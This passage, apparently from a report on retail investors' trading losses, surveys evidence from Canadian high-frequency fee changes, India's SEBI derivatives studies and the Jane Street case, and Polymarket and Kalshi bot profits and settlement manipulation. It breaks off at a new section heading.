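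Account size also makes a difference. *Understanding Retail Investors* (Jones, Shi and colleagues, 2022) divided millions of Chinese investors into five groups by account size, using complete records from 2016 to 2019. People with smaller accounts tended to buy shares that then fell and sell shares that then rose, but the groups differed a great deal. An average for all small investors can therefore hide both those who lose heavily and those who do well.

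### Habits that lose money to anyone

Barber and Odean blame much of small investors' losses on overconfidence. People who overrate their judgment trade too often, and each trade costs money. Attention also seems to matter in the options market. De Silva and colleagues found that purchases before earnings reports were concentrated in companies the media had already covered. They also found that investors put off selling options that had lost value, a common reluctance to admit a loss that economists call the disposition effect.

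Another common explanation is that people trade because they like cheap bets with a small chance of a huge payoff, as in a lottery. The evidence is mixed. The popularity of cheap weekly options fits this explanation. But before earnings reports, small investors mostly bought options whose fixed price was close to the current share price, and they bought long-dated options as readily as short-dated ones. A gambler would usually prefer options that expire soon and pay off only after a large move. To explain trading in Brazil, Chague and Giovannetti point to people's need for income during the pandemic and to heavy advertising by companies that sell trading courses.

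A person with these habits would lose money to a human dealer too. In the straddle example, the customer who pays $11 loses $1.50 on average, whoever sells the straddle. To measure how much machines add to these losses, researchers need cases where the technology changed but people's habits stayed roughly the same.

### When Canada made fast quoting more expensive

In April 2012 the regulator that monitors trading on Canada's exchanges began charging traders for every message they sent, including new quotes and cancellations. It had previously charged only for trades. The new charge fell mostly on market-making programs, which send many messages for each trade they make because they have to update their quotes whenever anything changes.

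*Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) uses Toronto Stock Exchange records to compare March with April 2012 for 248 companies. Each order carried an identifier for the trading desk or program that sent it. The researchers knew that 125 of the identifiers belonged to desks handling small investors' orders. Based on behavior in February, they classed 94 others as message-intensive, and these sent about 82% of all messages. Canadian rules required small investors' orders to go to public markets rather than through wholesalers, so small investors traded directly with the fast programs.

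The charge was about 0.022 cents a message. An average message-intensive trader sent 250,000 messages a day, which would have cost about $55. But nobody knew the rate in advance, and these traders cut their messages by about 31%. The spread across the market widened by 9%. Small investors paid no more than before on market orders, but their limit orders did worse because they filled more often just before the price moved against them. This was unexpected, because the theory being tested predicted no change for slow traders.

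In a version dated 2018, Malinova and colleagues reported a clearer loss for small investors. The market's spread rose by 13%. Small investors' effective spreads, which compare the price a customer got with the midpoint of the best quotes, widened by 9%, and 30% fewer of their aggressive orders traded. Institutions' costs on orders that traded at once rose by almost 29%.

The two versions disagree about market orders, but neither shows small investors gaining when the fast programs pulled back. This is the best evidence that market-making machines help small investors more than they hurt them. The 2013 version compares two neighboring months and adjusts for volatility in the American market, but other events in April could still have affected the results. The charge also discouraged programs that post quotes, so the evidence may not apply to the many programs that profit at small investors'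 expense in other ways.

Toronto records covering a longer period show similar results. In *The Impact of High Frequency Traders on Retail and Institutional Traders*, the same three researchers found that small investors' losses on market orders closely followed the spread and shrank between 2006 and 2012. The results for limit orders, which made up 45% of small investors' trading, were mixed.

Menkveld (2015), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, explains why small investors may benefit when large ones don't. A small investor can usually fill a whole order at the best quoted price, so a narrower spread clearly saves them money. A pension fund has to split its order into many pieces, so its main concern is how far the price moves while it is trading.

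Fast firms take money from small investors in some markets. In October 2010, 65 high-frequency firms made $23 million trading S&P 500 futures, according to IR Impact's *Retail investors lose most in trade with high-frequency traders, study shows* (2012), which described research by the chief economist of the American futures regulator. Most of the profit came from other active traders, but small traders lost the most on each contract. The researchers measured short-term losses and couldn't tell what those small traders would have paid if only slower market makers had been available.

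For shares, the cost of the fastest trading looks small. The study of races on the London Stock Exchange estimated it at 0.005% of the value traded. A household that replaced 75% of its portfolio in a year would buy and sell a total of 150% of its holdings, so races would cost it about 0.0075 percentage points of return. That is one two-hundredth of the 1.5 points by which the average American household trailed the market in the 1990s.

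### Counting cars from space

Traders with better information seem to be a more serious problem for small investors than faster traders. Several years ago, companies began selling counts of the cars outside chain stores, taken from satellite images. Hedge funds bought them, but few small investors could afford to.

Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, studied what changed when satellite coverage of major retailers began. Investors with the data could trade profitably before the next sales report, especially when the news was going to be bad. Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them hoping to buy them back for less, became better informed. Individual investors' purchases became less informed, and the shares became harder to trade around the reports.

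Suppose a retailer's car parks are half empty, its shares trade at $40 and its next report will push them down to $36. A fund with satellite counts of the cars borrows shares and sells them at $40. A small investor who likes the stores buys some of them and loses $4 a share when the report comes out. Before the satellite data existed, the investor might have bought the same shares from someone who knew no more than they did. In a summary of the study on his website, Painter writes that the profits came at the expense of individual investors, who tended to be on the other side of these trades.

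Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to measuring what AI does to small investors, because software that recognizes objects can count cars in far more images than people could. But the advantage came from having the images. A fund could have gotten the same information by hiring students to count the cars, though later and at a higher cost. The harm might also shrink if the data became cheap enough for everyone to buy, as it does in Grossman and Stiglitz's model when the cost of research falls. This may happen faster with language models that read company reports than it did with satellite images, since the reports are free.

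### How to isolate AI's share

To find out how much AI adds to small investors' losses, a researcher would have to compare trading in which only the AI changed. Suppose a market maker replaces its fixed rules with a learned model for half of the shares it trades and leaves the rest alone. The table gives invented figures for what small investors lose on every $100 they trade, to all other traders together:

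| | Before the change | After the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares traded with the new model | 40 cents | 46 cents | 6 cents |
| Shares traded with the old rules | 41 cents | 43 cents | 2 cents |

Losses also rose by 2 cents on shares the model did not trade, perhaps because people were trading more recklessly. The model therefore accounts for 4 cents of the 6-cent rise on the shares it trades. That is about 9% of the 46 cents small investors now lose on those shares, so attributing the whole loss to the model would greatly overstate its effect.

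Nobody outside the trading firms has the information needed to measure how much learned models add to small investors' losses. The Canadian records identified each program, but the researchers had to guess its strategy from its behavior. Regulators could ask firms to report when they switch to learned models and in which shares. But a firm would probably start with the shares in which it expected to gain the most, which would make the model look more harmful than it would be elsewhere. An unexpected failure that took a model offline for a few hours would give a fairer test, if the firm kept trading with simpler rules.

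The researcher would also have to count small investors' total losses, including those to other firms. If an AI trader makes $1 million from small investors that a slower rival would otherwise have made, the profit goes to the AI trader's owners instead of the rival's, but the small investors lose no more than they would have anyway.

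## Who won what small investors lost in India's derivatives market?

Individuals in India lost a little over ₹1 trillion (about $10.6 billion) on derivatives in the year to March 2026. Other traders won roughly 70% of that, and brokers, exchanges and the government took the rest. These estimates are based on data from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator. SEBI has records for both sides of the market, which the researchers who studied Brazil's day traders did not have.

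Most of the money changed hands in index options, which pay according to the level of a share index on the day they expire. Many people buy them on that day, when they cost little and a small move in the index can multiply their value or wipe it out within hours.

### Gains and losses of every trader

Patankar and Rath (2026), in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, used data from India's two main stock exchanges covering all 8.8 million individuals who traded derivatives in the year to March 2026 and everyone they traded with. Amounts are in crore (₹1 crore is ₹10 million), before brokerage, fees and taxes.

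| Category | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | −97,882 | −72,243 |
| Proprietary trading firms | +45,955 | +44,483 |
| Foreign funds | +31,085 | +13,896 |
| Companies, trusts and others | +10,392 | +8,092 |
| Partnerships | +4,737 | +2,953 |
| Mutual funds | +5,613 | +2,595 |
| Banks, insurers and other Indian institutions | +101 | +225 |

Each column adds up to zero, apart from rounding, as it should for derivatives before costs. In both years individuals were the only group that lost money.

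The categories don't show how much of the money left India. "Foreign funds" here means everyone registered as a foreign portfolio investor, and some of the proprietary firms belong to foreign groups.

About 91% of the individuals' loss came from options, where market direction mattered little. Between April and June 2025, individuals lost ₹18,878 crore on options after costs, even though the Nifty, India's main share index, rose 9%. Their futures results followed the market, with a profit in that quarter and a loss of ₹8,081 crore in early 2026, when the Nifty fell 15%. Their options losses in both rising and falling markets suggest that they paid too much for options, rather than misjudging the market's direction.

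A second SEBI study, described in Open Magazine's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained*, found that nearly 97% of individuals mainly bought options and about 2% mainly sold them. Market makers may be collecting most of what these buyers lose, as with American small investors before earnings reports, but SEBI's data don't separate the bid-ask spread from other causes of loss.

### What brokers, exchanges and the state took

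To measure costs, SEBI collected customer records from 15 large brokers, covering 7.9 million people, or about 90% of individual traders. After costs, 87.7% of them lost money, and together they lost ₹91,685 crore, an average of about ₹116,700 ($1,200) per person.

Their transaction costs came to ₹24,859 crore. Patankar and Rath give the percentages, which imply these amounts:

| Recipient | Share of costs | ₹ crore |
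|---|---|---|
| Brokers | 44.3% | 11,000 |
| Government, through the securities transaction tax | 26.7% | 6,600 |
| Exchanges | 15.8% | 3,900 |
| Government, through goods and services tax | 11.0% | 2,700 |
| Government, through stamp duty | 1.3% | 300 |
| SEBI, through its own fee | 0.9% | 200 |

Brokers therefore received the most, and the government received nearly as much, about ₹9,700 crore. Costs left some 440,000 people who had made money on their trades with a net loss.

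The ₹91,685 crore is a sample's net loss, so it can't be compared directly with the ₹72,243 crore in the earlier table, which is the gross loss for all individuals. Patankar and Rath suggest multiplying the sample's net loss by about 1.11 and its costs by about 1.25 to estimate totals for all individuals. The first adjustment gives a net loss of about ₹102,000 crore. Adding the adjusted costs, about ₹31,000 crore, to the gross loss gives ₹103,000 crore. Both estimates imply that costs made up about 30% of what individuals lost. In Taiwan in the 1990s, brokers and the state took about two-thirds of individuals' losses.

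The average individual trader's net loss rose by about ₹2,700 in the year to March 2026. Losses to other traders fell by about ₹3,700 per person, but costs rose by about ₹6,400. Over half of the increase in costs came from the securities transaction tax, which the government had raised in October 2024. Individuals paid ₹6,645 crore of this tax, five times as much as four years earlier.

### Who the losers were

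People who declared an annual income below ₹500,000, about $5,200, made up 73% of traders. They did 43% of the trading and bore 53% of the losses. Their average loss was about ₹102,600, more than a fifth of a year's declared income for anyone in the group. Their losses equaled 39% of the value of the shares they owned, compared with 2% for people who declared more than ₹10 million.

SEBI had income data for only 55% of the traders in its sample, and some people may declare less than they earn. The comparison with trading volume is also rough, because SEBI counts futures at the full value of the contract but options only at their price. If richer people trade more futures, this method inflates their share of trading and makes poorer people's losses look more disproportionate.

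About three-quarters of traders had less than ₹100,000 in shares and share funds, and this group bore 65% of the losses. On average they owned about ₹10,300 of shares, traded ₹1.7 crore of derivatives in the year and lost about ₹100,000. They owned too little for hedging to explain trading on that scale.

The 23% of losing traders who lost more than ₹100,000 accounted for 90% of total losses. Experience didn't help much. Just under 88% of new traders lost money, the same share as among those who had traded in earlier years. Open Magazine reports that about 90% of people who lost two years in a row and kept trading lost again the next year.

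### Did the algorithms win it?

Patankar and Rath report that 99% of the gross profit of proprietary firms and foreign funds went to "algo entities". This is weaker evidence of a technological divide between firms and individuals than it looks, though news reports have taken it as proof.

SEBI counts a trader as an algo entity, and all of its profit as algo profit, if it placed at least one automated order during the year. Nearly all large trading firms use some automation, so the label may mostly separate big professional firms from everyone else. It also applies whether or not a program learned from data, so the 99% can't be read as the share won by AI.

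Individuals labeled as algorithmic traders lost ₹51,728 crore over two years, 30% of the individuals' total. They made up about 15% of individual traders in the year to March 2026. Many of them had never run a trading program. Brokers automatically close intraday positions that customers leave open, typically after 3:20 p.m., and the exchanges' records can flag those orders as algorithmic. SEBI doesn't separate these customers from people who wrote or rented a program, so the data don't show how well small investors' own algorithms did.

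Companies and trusts that placed no automated orders still made ₹3,417 crore over the two years, about a quarter of that category's profit.

The winnings also went to very few firms. The ten proprietary firms that traded most earned ₹33,124 crore in the year to March 2026, or 74.5% of all proprietary profits. SEBI picked them by trading volume, so the ten most profitable firms may have earned even more. These ten did 85% of proprietary trading in options, where proprietary firms made nearly all their money, and they earned a little less per rupee traded than smaller rivals. That looks more like market making on a huge scale, with a small margin on each trade, than like ten firms forecasting far better than everyone else. Patankar and Rath write that profit was more concentrated than trading, but that doesn't match their options figures.

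A profit on derivatives can also offset a loss elsewhere. A fund that owns ₹100 crore of shares and sells futures on them gains ₹5 crore on the futures if share prices fall 5%, but it loses ₹5 crore on the shares. SEBI's totals include only the gain. Mutual funds made three-quarters of their derivatives profit on futures, so some of that profit may have offset losses on shares. Foreign funds do only about 7% of the trading but hold between a quarter and a third of all open contracts, which Patankar and Rath interpret as a sign of hedging.

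For the biggest trading firms, losses on shares probably offset little of their derivatives profits. NSE's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) breaks down Jane Street's results in India between January 2023 and March 2025. The American firm, which also fills orders for Robinhood's customers, made ₹43,289 crore on index options and lost ₹7,687 crore on futures and shares. With a small profit on other options, its net profit was ₹36,502 crore, or about $4.3 billion. Only ₹288 crore of the losses were on shares, the one part that SEBI's derivatives totals would miss. Neither set of figures includes positions outside India.

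### SEBI's case against Jane Street

SEBI accuses Jane Street of winning part of that money by manipulating an index. It began investigating the firm in April 2024, after news reports about a lawsuit in which Jane Street claimed that others were using its secret strategy for Indian options. In February 2025 the National Stock Exchange, on SEBI's instructions, warned the firm against taking very large positions, and SEBI alleges that the firm still took them in May. On July 3, 2025, SEBI barred four Jane Street companies from the market and ordered them to hand over ₹4,843 crore, which Fortune (2025) put at $570 million. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) reports that the allegations cover 18 expiry days.

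The alleged scheme depends on the market for Bank Nifty options being much larger than the market for the shares behind the index, which tracks 12 banks. On January 17, 2024, one of the days in question, trading in the options was 353 times as large as trading in the banks' shares, by SEBI's measure of exposure. About 1.6 million traders bought or sold the options, while only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks in the index. A firm could therefore move the index with a fairly small amount of money and profit on a much larger position in options.

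Suppose the index stands at 1,000, and an option to buy it at 1,000 costs ₹8. A firm buys enough bank shares to push the index up to 1,010, and the option rises to ₹13. People who see the index climbing buy 10 million options from the firm at ₹13. The firm then sells its shares, the index falls back, and the options drop to ₹7. The firm loses ₹20 million by buying shares at high prices and selling them at low ones, but gains ₹6 on each option, or ₹60 million, which the option buyers lose. SEBI also alleges that the firm sometimes pushed the index near the end of an expiry day, when the closing level decides what options pay.

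Jane Street denies market manipulation. Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that the bank shares moved regardless of the firm's trading and rose when it was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also says that surveillance reports by SEBI and the NSE found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

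The profit figures alone can't settle SEBI's case against Jane Street. If options are too expensive compared with shares, a firm that sells the options and buys the shares may also profit on options and lose on shares, while helping to bring the two prices back into line. SEBI says large trading profits don't indicate anything illegal. The case depends on the timing and size of the trades, and on whether they moved prices further than other trading would have. Jane Street's selling could have had that effect even while shares were rising, since they might have risen more without it.

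The trading ban lapsed once Jane Street put the ₹4,843 crore in escrow, which holds the money until the case is over. SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) says that an order to refrain from manipulation remains in force, and the exchanges must monitor the firm until SEBI finishes its investigation. As of October 2026, Jane Street had not resumed trading in India.

That month the two sides argued over evidence. Jane Street wants trading logs with times, prices, quantities and the names of its counterparties, the traders on the other side of its trades. SEBI says it has already supplied the logs without the names, which it considers irrelevant because it doesn't accuse the counterparties of colluding. It also told the tribunal that the firm was asking for an "absurd" amount of data, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data*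 (2026). The tribunal finished hearing these arguments on October 21 and reserved its decision, Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported. That decision will concern only the records, and neither the tribunal nor SEBI has made a final finding on manipulation.

The withheld names could show how much of Jane Street's profit came from individuals rather than other firms. The money in escrow is about 13% of what the firm made in India over the period, so even if SEBI proves its whole case, the rest would count as ordinary trading profit.

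Foreign funds' profits fell by 55% in the year to March 2026, and Jane Street was out of the market for most of that year. If its rivals had taken its place, proprietary firms should have earned more, but their profits fell by 3%. Individuals' gross losses fell by 26%. Jane Street's absence may have saved them money, but 18% fewer individuals traded that year, and SEBI's study doesn't identify individual firms, so the cause remains unclear.

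### The curbs of November 2024

SEBI had already tightened the rules before it acted against Jane Street. From November 20, 2024, it limited each exchange to weekly options on one index. Previously, some index had options expiring on almost every trading day. SEBI also raised the minimum size of an index contract to between ₹1.5 million and ₹2 million, and required option sellers to set aside more money on expiry days. It later required buyers to pay the full price of an option upfront. The Ministry of Finance's *Regulations for Retail Investors* (2025) also reports that exchanges must register trading algorithms, and that brokers must warn customers at login that nine out of ten individuals lose money on futures and options.

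The number of people trading derivatives fell by about 25%, from 6.8 million to 5.0 million, between the quarter before the curbs and the first quarter of 2025. About 4.6 million people who had traded derivatives the year before did not trade them in the year to March 2026. Trading in options on their expiry day fell from 70% to 59% of index option trading.

Total trading soon recovered. Traders spent an average of about ₹66,000 crore a day on index options before the curbs and about ₹55,000 crore in the following months, but by March 2026 the figure had reached ₹118,000 crore. Higher prices may explain some of the rebound, since options cost more when markets are volatile and the Nifty fell sharply that quarter. The share of index option trading in weekly options, which had dropped from 98% to 82%, also returned to 97% because traders moved to the weekly contracts that remained.

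SEBI doesn't claim that the curbs caused any of this. Participation had started to fall before they took effect, and the transaction tax had risen only seven weeks before the curbs. Patankar and Rath describe the link as one of timing.

Most of the people who left were not the ones losing the most. The number of people who traded less than ₹10,000 a year fell by 37%, while the number who traded more than ₹10 crore rose by 3%. People who traded less than ₹100,000 in the year to March 2026 lost ₹662 crore in total, or 0.7% of the sample's net loss. The fifth of individuals who traded more than ₹1 crore lost ₹75,603 crore, or 82%. Curbs that raise the cost of entry keep out many people who would have lost a little, but do much less for heavy traders, who can meet a higher minimum and continue to lose.

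## Who wins on prediction markets?

India's records show which groups won and lost, but little about how the winners did it. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so anyone can follow an account from its first trade to its final profit or loss. The busiest accounts there have together taken more than $130 million from everyone else by getting better prices rather than by being right more often. Most of these accounts still lost money, and outsiders don't know how many of them use AI.

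### A contract that pays a dollar

People on a prediction market trade contracts on questions such as whether Arsenal will win the Premier League. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a No contract does the opposite. When Yes costs 60 cents and No costs 40 cents, the prices imply a chance of about 60%. A Yes buyer and a No buyer together put in $1, and whoever is right collects it.

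Prediction markets, like options, have no market return for traders to share, as Levine points out in *The Robots Make the Predictions* (2026), so the benchmark is zero before fees.

Skill is easier to measure on prediction markets than in share trading. Each contract ends up worth either $1 or nothing, so researchers can compare the price of every purchase with the final payout instead of estimating the contract's value. On Polymarket they can also see which account, or "wallet", made each trade, though not who owns the wallet or whether a program runs it. Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, doesn't release results for individual users. Trading on the two platforms totaled $24.2 billion in April 2026, up from $1.8 billion a year earlier, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026).

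### Right more often, but losing money

Joshua Della Vedova, a business school professor at the University of San Diego, studied 222 million Polymarket trades. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reports his finding that retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated accounts picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million.

The explanation is the price. For contracts held to the end:

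average profit per contract = share of contracts that win − average price paid

Here are two people who each buy 100 contracts:

| Price paid | Contracts that win | Cost | Payout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 55 | $50 | $55 | $5 gain |
| 85 cents | 80 | $85 | $80 | $5 loss |

The buyer at 85 cents is right far more often but still loses money, because a correct bet earns only 15 cents and a wrong one loses 85.

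Della Vedova distinguishes forecasting, which is picking the right side, from execution, which is getting a good price. Among human traders the two skills were almost unrelated. Accurate traders tended to arrive after the price had moved. On average, bots bought more than eight days before a contract's outcome was settled, and casual traders bought about three days before. This difference in timing accounted for roughly 70% of the bots' advantage. The rest came from better order execution, including earning the spread with limit orders instead of paying it.

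Buying early can't be profitable by itself, though. If a contract at 50 cents really has a 50% chance, someone who buys it eight days ahead breaks even on average. Early buyers profit only if they pay less than the contract is worth, either because they can tell which prices are wrong or because a hurried seller accepts too little. Spotting a wrong price is a kind of forecasting, even if the buyer is right only half the time. Della Vedova's method counts both sources of profit as execution, so his subtitle, "Execution, not Information", slightly overstates his results.

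Bots can also make money at 49.9% accuracy without trying to predict events. Suppose a program buys Yes from one customer at 48 cents and No from another at 49 cents. It has paid 97 cents for a pair of contracts that will pay $1, so it makes 3 cents whatever happens, and exactly half of its bets are right. Most automated trading on prediction markets exploits simple pricing gaps like this one, according to Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*. The article cites a 2025 paper that estimated such trading took about $40 million out of Polymarket in the year to April 2025.

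Della Vedova repeated the test on 14.1 million option contracts traded on Cboe, an American exchange. Forecasting and execution were again separate skills, but unlike on Polymarket, traders who were right more often also made more money. He attributes the difference to options traders having to choose a strike price and an expiry date as well as a direction. The Polymarket result therefore doesn't imply that small investors who lose money on options in India or America are good forecasters who pay too much.

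### Do the winners know more?

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted limit orders, while unsuccessful ones used market orders.

Edelstein (2026), in *You Are Almost Certainly Not Making Money At Polymarket*, reports that in an earlier version of the study, which covered 70 million trades, a user who only posted prices was nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than one who only accepted them. The typical user had never posted a price. Switching to limit orders would not necessarily make an ordinary user profitable, however. Three of the researchers told Investments & Wealth Review (*Predictably Unprofitable*, 2026) that the biggest losers also act as market makers.

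The earlier version also found that Polymarket's prices were accurate on the whole. Contracts priced at 30 cents paid off about 30% of the time. Yet the top 2% of traders bought contracts that turned out to be worth, on average, 8 to 15 cents more than they had paid. Akey and his co-authors took this as a sign that the winners could identify wrong prices, while Della Vedova would count much the same gap as good execution.

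Researchers at London Business School and Yale make a stronger case that information matters. They analyzed 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and $13.7 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of the accounts profited persistently, and their trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes (Gomez-Cram, *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*). These accounts also traded on news as soon as it came out. Other people's losses paid for their work, and the public got better forecasts. In a separate study, the same group found that prediction markets correctly predicted 78% of company earnings results a day ahead, against 62% for Wall Street analysts.

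Skill explains only part of the profits, however. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that the skilled accounts and the market makers together took a little over 30% of them. Only 44% of the skilled accounts still looked skilled in later data. Some of the other winners were presumably just lucky.

A few winners had inside information. American authorities have charged a soldier with making more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, and a Google employee with making $1.2 million from internal company data. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir found more than 210,000 suspicious Polymarket bets, which won nearly 70% of the time, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. But Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners.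 Both findings could be true if insiders place many modest bets while the largest profits go to market makers.

### Most bots lose too

Bloomberg counted every Polymarket wallet active since the start of 2025, about two million. More than 100,000 of them lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as gained that much (Silverman, Popper and Patino, *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*). Almost half made or lost less than $10. The accounts that Bloomberg classed as bots made a total of $131 million, and all other accounts lost the same total. Most of the bots' profit went to 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000.

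Bloomberg's figure doesn't independently confirm Della Vedova's $133 million, because Bloomberg applied his definition of a bot to the same blockchain over a shorter period. He counts an account as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades on the days it is active or has made 1,000 trades in all. He found 73,935 bots this way, according to LeCompte in *Prediction Versus Execution*. Because his records run for more than three years, the rule would include a person who placed one bet a day by hand throughout, but it could miss a program that made 300 trades in a month. The rule may also make bots look more profitable than they are, because a program that loses all its money after 200 trades never reaches 1,000.

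Even so, a majority of the bots lost money in both counts. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) reports the same pattern among 11,989 Polymarket accounts it followed for six weeks in May and June 2026. The typical user lost less than $2. Accounts that made at least 1,000 trades typically lost about $140, and 33% of them lost more than $1,000, while 27% made more than $1,000. Trading as often as a bot is not enough to win, and the bots' collective profit comes from a few very successful accounts.

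One trader can also own several wallets and take opposite sides of the same contract, which would make one person look like both a winner and a loser. Some users trade with themselves to inflate their volume and earn cryptocurrency rewards, a practice called wash trading. Columbia University researchers have tried to measure wash trading on Polymarket, but they describe their figures as estimates (Fortune, 2025).

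Silverman and her colleagues argue that wash trading probably has little effect on profit totals, because wash traders don't hold positions for long. But it could pull the bots' measured accuracy toward 50%, because wash traders make many trades and so count as bots, and one who buys equal amounts of Yes and No is right half the time. Akey and colleagues flag suspected wash trades in *Polymarket Users* (2026), a public version of their data, but don't remove them from the main profit figures.

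Polymarket declined Bloomberg's request for comment on the research. Its users' results haven't obviously improved since. More than half of the accounts that bet on the November 2026 U.S. midterms lost money, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

### Kalshi's half a billion dollars

The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, had records of Kalshi's trades but not of who made them, so it treated everyone who accepted an existing offer as a retail trader. By this method, retail traders lost $583.5 million between Kalshi's launch in July 2021 and May 2026, on more than 400 million trades worth over $32 billion. That is about 1.8 cents per dollar traded. Sports bets accounted for $371.6 million of the loss.

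The method puts some traders in the wrong group. A hedge fund that accepts a badly priced offer counts as retail, so its profit hides some of ordinary users' losses, and an amateur who posts an offer counts as a professional. The institute had planned more work on the data, but Dune, the company that published it, closed public access on May 15, 2026. Two days earlier, the website Sportico had used the data to report that retail bettors lost $117 million in 2026 on parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all occur. Dune, which now charges $40,000 for access, denies that the events were connected.

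Kalshi's users also tend to bet on things happening. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) uses 41.6 million Kalshi trades to show that people buy too much Yes in markets that mostly end in No. If an event has a 10% chance and buyers push the price of Yes up to 12 cents, someone who buys 100 contracts pays $12 and gets back $10 on average, a loss of 17%. The market maker on the other side pays $88 for the No contracts and gets back $90 on average. This profit helps market makers cover what they lose to better-informed traders, so they can keep their spreads fairly narrow.

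In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees, while expensive ones earned a small profit. So 85 cents is a bad price only when the event's real chance is below 85%, as it was for the losing buyer in the example.

Kalshi says it is fairer than a sportsbook because its users trade with one another, but those users include trading firms and hedge funds that it recruits as market makers, as well as its own trading arm, Kalshi Trading (Davis-Diver, 2026, in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*). Kalshi rejected a report by analysts at the bank Citizens that suggested its users lose proportionately more than customers of sports betting apps, but it has acknowledged that nearly three times as many of its users lose money as make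 it. That roughly matches a survey in Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026).

Sportsbooks often limit or ban people who win consistently, but Polymarket doesn't (Chepkova, 2026, *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*). This is fairer to skilled traders, but it also leaves everyone else trading against them.

### Pushing the price of Bitcoin

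Some traders have apparently won by changing the outcome. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price ends a five-minute window at or above where it started.

Suppose Bitcoin is $5 below its starting price with 15 seconds left in the betting window, and "Up" contracts cost 20 cents. A trader buys 10,000 of them for $2,000, then buys enough bitcoin to raise its price by $12 and hold it there until the window closes. The contracts pay $10,000. The price of Bitcoin then falls back, and the trader loses $1,000 selling the coins, leaving a profit of $7,000. The people who sold the Up contracts lose $8,000. SEBI accuses Jane Street of a similar scheme with an Indian share index.

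Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of settlement manipulation on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract launched, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window grew by about 50%. They classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 in all, as manipulated. A side that the market gave at least a 90% chance of winning lost 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time in manipulated windows when the late trading pushed against it.

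The researchers identified 821 of about 243,000 wallets as likely manipulators. Over two months, these wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even the rest of the time. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows, and market makers lost $0.6 million.

These figures are less certain than they look because the researchers picked the 821 wallets for having made money in those windows, and some of the traders may just have been lucky. Some of the late trading was also probably genuine, since most of the late price movement lasted at least ten seconds after the close. In that time, the price reversed about a quarter of the movement in the closest contests and a tenth in the others.

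Market makers could also have an innocent reason to trade late, since one that has sold Up contracts might buy bitcoin to protect itself against a rise. Dai and his colleagues reply that a market maker would do this gradually, not in a burst at the end. They add that it would have almost nothing to protect against once one side was nearly certain to win, yet late trading reversed many of these nearly certain results.

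Polymarket changed the rule in August 2026, weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study. It now settles the contract on Bitcoin's average price over the last 60 seconds. In the example, a $12 push in the last ten seconds would raise that average by only $2, and the Up contracts would still lose. The researchers found that the signs of manipulation largely disappeared after the change.

The researchers also applied their method to the 79 days before the change and identified 921 wallets, which had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. Over the next 79 days, the same wallets made $8,000. Because these wallets were chosen for having won, they would probably have done worse later anyway. But the spike in late Bitcoin trading also faded, and that doesn't depend on which wallets were chosen. A longer window also seems to help, since late trading on Binance rose by only about 7% when Polymarket's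 fifteen-minute contracts closed.

### How much of this is AI?

Like exchange records, the blockchain doesn't show how a program reached its decision. The $133 million is therefore evidence about automation, and most of these bots follow simple rules that don't require AI.

Early attempts to let language models choose the bets lost money. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave a group of models real money to trade on both platforms. Between February 9 and March 9, 2026, they lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. One month is a short test, and the results may not hold for newer models.

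AI may matter more for helping traders write and run ordinary bots than for trading directly. The Roosevelt Institute cites a Wall Street Journal report about a prediction-market firm that spent more than $200,000 a year on data feeds and "AI coding agents and servers."

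## Who keeps the winners' profits?

Bots on Polymarket won $131 million from other users after the start of 2025, by Bloomberg's count. Jane Street, the trading firm that SEBI accuses of manipulating an Indian index, took in more than that on an average trading day in 2025. The split of such winnings among a firm's owners, staff, suppliers and clients depends largely on how hard each is to replace.

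### What the largest firms earn

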